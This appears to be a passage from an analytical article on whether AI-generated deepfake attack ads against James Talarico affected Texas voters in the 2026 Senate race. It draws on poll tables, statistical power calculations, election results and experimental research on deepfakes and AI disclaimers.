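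Critical coverage also spread the ads. The Advocate ended its article on "King James" with a YouTube player and an invitation to watch the "fake AI-generated ad". That warning is clearer than any known to have appeared in the ad itself. But YouTube generally counts plays on other sites toward a video's total, so readers who disapproved of the ad could still have made it look more popular. Labeling an ad as fake may not undo the impression it leaves. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who recognize a fake "might still have negative emotions" about the person in it.

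Tuquero illustrated the PolitiFact article with screenshots so readers could recognize the Citizens for Sanity ads without playing them. She still printed the lyrics, because the fact-check would have been hard to follow without them. The ads already had a large audience on Facebook by then, so refusing to describe them would have protected few people.

Other sites then republished the stories. A television station on California's central coast carried Dale's CNN article about the March video, and Jewish World Review carried Shuham's article from the Post. Many of their readers could not vote in Texas, but KERA, the public radio station for North Texas, carried Asch's story.

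No outlet appears to have published how many people saw the ads through news stories. Meta's impression count for the Citizens for Sanity ads also does not show how many impressions came from people who had first heard about the ads in the news.

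## What is known about the effect on Texas voters

Texas polls barely moved after Ken Paxton released "King James" in September, and James Talarico won the election by 12 points. Neither fact shows whether the AI ads worked, because other events in the race could also have affected the polls and the result. No public poll appears to have asked Texans whether they had seen the ads or whether the ads changed their vote. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that researchers ran elsewhere, using videos of other people.

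### The polls before and after "King James"

The Texas Politics Project's *Texas 2026 U.S. Senate Poll Tracker* (2026) lists 31 nonpartisan polls from June 1 to November 1. The Advocate cited three of them when it covered the ad "King James". Pollsters finished all three before September 8, when the first reports of the ad appeared, so these polls are a baseline and can't show how voters reacted to it. They come first in the table, followed by every later poll on the tracker.

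| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Margin of error | Talarico | Paxton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson College | Aug. 9–10 | 1,000 LV | ±3.0 | 46 | 47 |
| University of Texas | Aug. 5–13 | 1,200 RV | ±2.8 | 42 | 39 |
| Univision/YouGov | Aug. 27–Sept. 4 | 1,000 RV | ±3.6 | 48 | 43 |
| NBC News/Mason-Dixon | Sept. 8–10 | 625 LV | ±4.0 | 46 | 43 |
| ReconMR | Sept. 8–11 | 614 LV | ±4.3 | 49 | 43 |
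| Emerson College | Sept. 12–14 | 1,000 LV | ±3.0 | 47 | 46 |
| Texas Southern University | Sept. 15–19 | 1,800 LV | ±2.3 | 47 | 46 |
| NPR/Marist | Sept. 17–20 | 1,139 RV | ±4.4 | 50 | 44 |
| Fox News | Sept. 24–28 | 881 LV | ±3.0 | 51 | 49 |
| New York Times/Siena | Sept. 21–30 | 615 LV | ±4.0 | 49 | 43 |
| University of Texas | Sept. 25–Oct. 5 | 861 LV | ±3.3 | 50 | 47 |
| YouGov | Sept. 28–Oct. 5 | 3,625 LV | ±3.0 | 50 | 44 |
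| ReconMR/Siena | Oct. 5–8 | 617 LV | ±4.4 | 48 | 44 |
| Marist | Oct. 8–11 | LV, size not listed | ±4.9 | 47 | 45 |
| University of Houston | Oct. 10–15 | 2,000 LV | ±2.2 | 48 | 46 |
| CBS News/YouGov | Oct. 8–16 | 1,343 LV | ±3.5 | 51 | 49 |
| Emerson College | Oct. 17–19 | 1,000 LV | ±3.1 | 48 | 46 |
| Fox News | Oct. 15–19 | 1,398 LV | ±2.5 | 49 | 49 |
| Univision/YouGov | Oct. 13–21 | 1,000 RV | ±3.8 | 50 | 45 |
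| Texas Southern University | Oct. 21–25 | 2,000 LV | ±2.2 | 49 | 47 |
| CNN/SSRS | Oct. 20–27 | 923 LV | ±4.2 | 49 | 43 |
| YouGov | Oct. 26–29 | 2,141 LV | ±2.9 | 51 | 47 |
| New York Times/Siena | Oct. 27–Nov. 1 | 1,215 LV | ±3.4 | 50 | 43 |

Most of these pollsters reported results for likely voters (LV), the people they expected to vote, and the others for all registered voters (RV). The margin of error, in percentage points, applies to each candidate's share and covers only random error from sampling.

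In the four June polls on the tracker, Paxton led by an average of just under one point. Talarico led by an average of 2.9 points in the seven polls from late July to early September, and by 3.5 points in the twenty polls after "King James" came out. These averages show no drop in Talarico's lead, though they count a poll of 600 people as much as a poll of 3,600.

The effect of the dress ad is harder to assess, because few pollsters surveyed Texas in early June. Of two polls from the week before it came out, one had the race tied and the other had Paxton ahead by 2 points. The New York Times and Siena found a tie later in June.

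Pollsters use different methods, so comparing each pollster's results over time is safer than comparing averages. Emerson had Talarico 1 point behind in August, 1 ahead in mid-September and 2 ahead in October. He led by 2 points in July, 1 in September and 2 in October in the Texas Southern University polls, and by 5 in both Univision polls. Only Fox News found a steady decline, from a 3-point lead in July to a tie in mid-October. Part of that decline came from a change in whom Fox counted, since the July figure was for registered voters, and Talarico still led 52 to 46 among them in October.

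### Why the polls could have missed an effect

Emerson interviewed 1,000 likely voters in August and another 1,000 in September. For a candidate near 50 percent, the margin of error on the change between two such polls is:

1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.044, or about 4.4 points

Talarico's share rose by 1 point between the two polls, which is well within that margin. If "King James" had lowered his share by 3 points, Emerson could easily have missed it. The margin on a change in his *lead* is nearly twice as large, because a voter who switches from one candidate to the other moves the lead by two votes.

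Averaging many polls reduces this sampling error, but it can't separate the ad's effect from the effects of other events in the same weeks. Talarico withdrew his "six sexes" claim on national television the day after the first reports of the ad. Republicans held their convention in Dallas that week, and advertising on the race increased sharply. A flat polling average could mean that "King James" had no effect, or that it hurt Talarico while something else helped him by about the same amount.

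### The result

Talarico won 5,447,080 votes to Paxton's 4,250,704, a margin of just under 1.2 million. *How Texas turned against Ken Paxton* (Radcliffe, 2026) reported the result as 55.1% to 43%. The eleven polls that began in October had given Talarico an average lead of 3.3 points, which underestimated his margin by almost 9 points. Even the most favorable of them, the last New York Times/Siena poll, underestimated it by 5.

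Polls underestimated Democrats in many places. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, compared final polling averages with the results and found that the average for Texas governor had favored the Republican, Greg Abbott, who lost to Gina Hinojosa by 7 points. That average was therefore off by at least 7 points in the same direction as the Senate average, which leaves only a point or two of the Senate miss that could be specific to Talarico and Paxton. A backlash against the AI ads that pollsters failed to detect could in theory explain that remainder.

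The most likely cause of the polling error has little to do with ads. Morris (2026) argues in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that pollsters mostly reached a representative set of people but guessed wrong about which of them would vote. National polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the US House vote, but Democrats were on track to win it by about 14. Fox's October poll of Texas fits this explanation, since Talarico's 6-point lead disappeared when Fox narrowed its sample to likely voters.

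#### Who moved

Several Republican attacks targeted Talarico's masculinity. Paxton called him "low-T" in May, and Citizens for Sanity showed him in a dress in June. Young men were a plausible audience for these attacks. Serrano (2026), in *Young Texas voters swung hard to James Talarico in U.S. Senate race*, reported from exit polls that voters aged 18 to 29 backed Talarico 79 to 19. Two years earlier, the same age group had favored the Democratic Senate candidate, Colin Allred, by only 8 points. Serrano reported that young men drove much of the shift.

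The direction of that swing is believable, but its size is less certain because exit polls interview relatively few young people in any one state. The swing makes it hard to argue that the masculinity attacks worked well on young men, but they may still have had some effect, since the swing might have been slightly larger without them.

The "King James" ad was about religion, so conservative Christians are the most relevant voters for judging its effect. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said on a podcast after the election that evangelicals "didn't show up with the same numbers and fervor" as before, according to Radcliffe. He also said the party had lost blue-collar voters, farmers and ranchers, young people and Hispanics. Ford, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Republicans lost ground in rural Texas*, also reported that rural Texans along the Louisiana border stayed home, while Talarico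 did well in the Panhandle.

If Cruz is right about evangelicals, the ad did not alarm enough of them into voting. But they might have stayed home for other reasons, including Paxton himself. His wife, Angela Paxton, filed for divorce citing adultery, and he never disputed her claims, as Radcliffe noted on election night.

Most people also voted before the last week of the campaign ended. KVIA's *Talarico’s early vote alone surpassed Paxton’s total in Texas Senate race* (2026) reported that Talarico would have won without any Election Day votes. That means more than three-quarters of his votes were in before November 3. A fake released on the final weekend, the timing lawmakers tend to worry about most, would have come after most of his supporters had voted.

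### Other explanations for a 12-point win

Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026. Murray (2026) reports in *Letter from Texas*, a University of Houston analysis, that they gained nine US Senate seats and at least 45 House seats. He points to President Trump's low approval ratings, the war with Iran, and the disappointment of young men, Hispanics and independents who had supported Trump in 2024. In Texas, Democrats won every statewide executive office, by margins of 5 to 7 points.

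*Latinos' rejection of GOP boosts Dems in Texas upsets* (Contreras, 2026) adds that Republicans had bet that Trump's gains among Latinos would become permanent. In Cameron County, on the Mexican border, Talarico won 68 to 30. Paxton's September ads in that area were about the economy, not religion or gender. Radcliffe suggests that immigration raids turned some Hispanic and suburban voters against Republicans. This is partly the Democrats' own account, so it deserves some caution, but it is at least as plausible as an explanation based on AI ads.

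The other statewide races offer a rough way to account for the national mood. Talarico won by 12 points, while Hinojosa, a Democrat running in the same state on the same day, won by 7. This gap of about 5 points doesn't prove that the AI ads backfired, or even that they did him no harm, because Paxton was not an ordinary Republican candidate and may explain some of it.

When Paxton won his third term as attorney general in 2022, his margin was only about 1 point smaller than Abbott's. Since then he had gone through an impeachment, a divorce filing and a primary full of attack ads about his record. Cobler (2026), in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*, notes that party leaders had warned before the runoff that nominating him could lose them the seat. If Paxton's scandals gained Talarico 8 points and the AI ads lost him 3, the gap with Hinojosa would be 5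 points, the same as if the scandals gained him 5 and the ads had no effect.

Hinojosa is also an imperfect comparison because Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick's football ad had shown a fake version of her too, along with one of Vikki Goodwin, who beat Patrick by 6 points.

The AI ads were also a small part of the advertising. The dress ad's reported budget was less than $1 million, which is under 1 percent of what advertisers spent on the race in three weeks of September. The leading pro-Talarico super PAC, Forward Texas, raised about $88 million through mid-October, according to Radcliffe. Elon Musk gave $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, which later directed much of it to helping Paxton.

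Republicans made many of the same charges in ads without AI. A voter who came to think Talarico was extreme on gender could have gotten that idea from Texas PAC's "Miriam", from a real clip of his 2021 speech, or from Trump, and no poll could show which source was responsible.

### What it would take to measure the effect

An experiment can separate an ad's effect from other influences on voters. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, show the ad to one, and ask both how they plan to vote. Because chance alone decides who sees the ad, any reliable difference between the groups' answers comes from the ad.

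The difficulty is the number of people required. Suppose "King James" lowered Talarico's share by 2 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that, using the usual 5 percent threshold for a false alarm, researchers would need:

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.02² = 9,800 people in each group

The 0.25 reflects an evenly divided electorate, where individual answers vary most. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold, the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of detection, and the 0.02 is the effect. The two groups together would need 19,600 people, more than five times the largest sample on the Texas tracker.

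An attack ad's effect may be smaller than two points. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published the results of 59 experiments on 49 political ads, with about 34,000 participants. On average, an ad moved people's choice of candidate by 0.7 points. Detecting an effect that small in a single experiment would take about 80,000 people per group. Researchers need fewer people if they ask how participants plan to vote both before and after showing the ad, since most answers stay the same and the few changes stand out.

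A loss of 2 points would not have changed the result of this election, but it could decide a race as close as Beto O'Rourke's in 2018.

County results could provide another test. Researchers sometimes compare neighboring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different ads. Doing so here would require knowing where each AI ad aired. The stations' public files might show this for some of the outside-group ads, but not for a video that people across Texas saw on X.

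### What voters said about fake videos

The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 1,568 likely voters about AI in campaigns. About nine in ten called fake videos of opponents unacceptable, even if the ad disclosed that they were fake.

With a result that lopsided, most Republicans must have called such videos unacceptable. If Republicans made up 45 percent of the sample and everyone who accepted the videos was a Republican, nearly four in five Republicans would still have rejected them. The responses also suggest that a larger disclaimer on the National Republican Senatorial Committee's March video would not have satisfied most voters.

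But voters who disapprove of a tactic may still vote for a candidate who uses it. People have long told pollsters that they dislike negative ads, and campaigns keep running them. A Republican who thought "King James" was unacceptable could still prefer Paxton to a Democrat on taxes, abortion or control of the Senate. The survey question was about the practice in general, so the results can't show whether people would have recognized the Talarico ads as examples of it, or put a joke about *The Sound of Music* in the same category as a realistic fake speech.

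### Whether a known fake still hurts its target

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that people can recognize a fake and still feel worse about the person in it. This would apply to both the dress ad, which few people thought was real, and "King James".

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, 2026) is the best direct test of whether warnings stop deepfakes from influencing people. It reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. People watched a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or a moral offense, and some of them first read a warning that the video was fake. Most participants still relied on the video when judging whether the person was guilty, including participants who said they believed the warning.

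This strongly supports O'Connor's general point, with some limits. Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that the task itself encouraged the answers, since people asked about guilt after watching a confession may assume they should use what they saw. The participants also had no other information to judge by, whereas by September Texans had seen months of ads by and about Talarico, and many had a firm opinion of him.

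An older Dutch experiment is closer in subject to "King James". In a study published in 2021 by Tom Dobber and colleagues, 278 people saw either a real video of a Christian Democratic politician or a version altered so that he seemed to joke about the crucifixion. People who saw the fake thought less of the politician afterward, but on average their opinion of his party did not change. A fake that offends religious voters can therefore hurt a religious politician, at least right after they watch it. The study didn't measure how long the effect lasts, and most Texans who saw "King James" saw it weeks before they voted.

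It is also unclear how much the video adds to the words. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested this on 5,750 Americans in a study published in 2025. They showed some participants deepfakes of Senator Elizabeth Warren in invented scandals and gave others the same scandals as audio or text. Up to half of the participants believed the deepfakes, but the videos were no more believable than the other versions and did not make people feel worse about Warren. If that holds for "King James", a narrator reading the false line about six genders might have hurt Talarico about as much as the deepfake did. However, the researchers made their videos before current AI tools existed, so a 2026 deepfake could produce a different result.

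AI labels generally do little to reduce persuasion. In an experiment published in 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label. The messages were written arguments about policies like paying college athletes, on which few people have strong views, so the 9.7-point figure is not a reliable estimate for ads in a Senate race. But the result is consistent with the idea that viewers can believe an AI disclaimer and still accept the ad's claim.

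### Whether AI hurts the candidate who uses it

Sarah Kreps, the Cornell researcher, thought the backlash against AI could also hurt Paxton. Voters on both the right and the left "want authenticity, not AI-generated slop," she told Axios.

In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed about 1,000 people political ads from fictional candidates. Some of the ads had the AI disclaimers that certain states require. When an attack ad had a disclaimer, people thought less of the candidate who ran it, but the disclaimer did not help the candidate being attacked.

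Fictional candidates have no loyal supporters or well-known scandals. Paxton had both, so the penalty for one AI ad was probably smaller for him than for an unknown candidate. Voters who had supported him through an impeachment were unlikely to abandon him over an ad with a fake Bible reading. Viewers also had to know that the ad was AI-generated before they could hold that against him, and they may not have learned it from "King James" itself. They could have learned it from news stories or from Talarico's reply ads in October.

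Kreps's argument applies less well to the outside groups, because they were not on the ballot. A viewer who disliked the dress ad would have had to blame Paxton for it, even though his campaign did not make it.

O'Connor's and Kreps's findings are compatible, because an ad can make people think less of both candidates. The effect on the election depends on which candidate the ad hurts more, and none of these experiments measured the harm to both for a well-known pair of candidates. Research on ordinary political ads suggests that the net effect of any one of the AI ads was probably less than a point or two in either direction. That is far too small to explain a 12-point win, and too small to rule out from the polls.

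Kreps also suggested that constant suspicion might become "tiring" and lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. If many Texans were doing so by October, new deepfakes would have done Talarico less harm and brought Paxton less blame.
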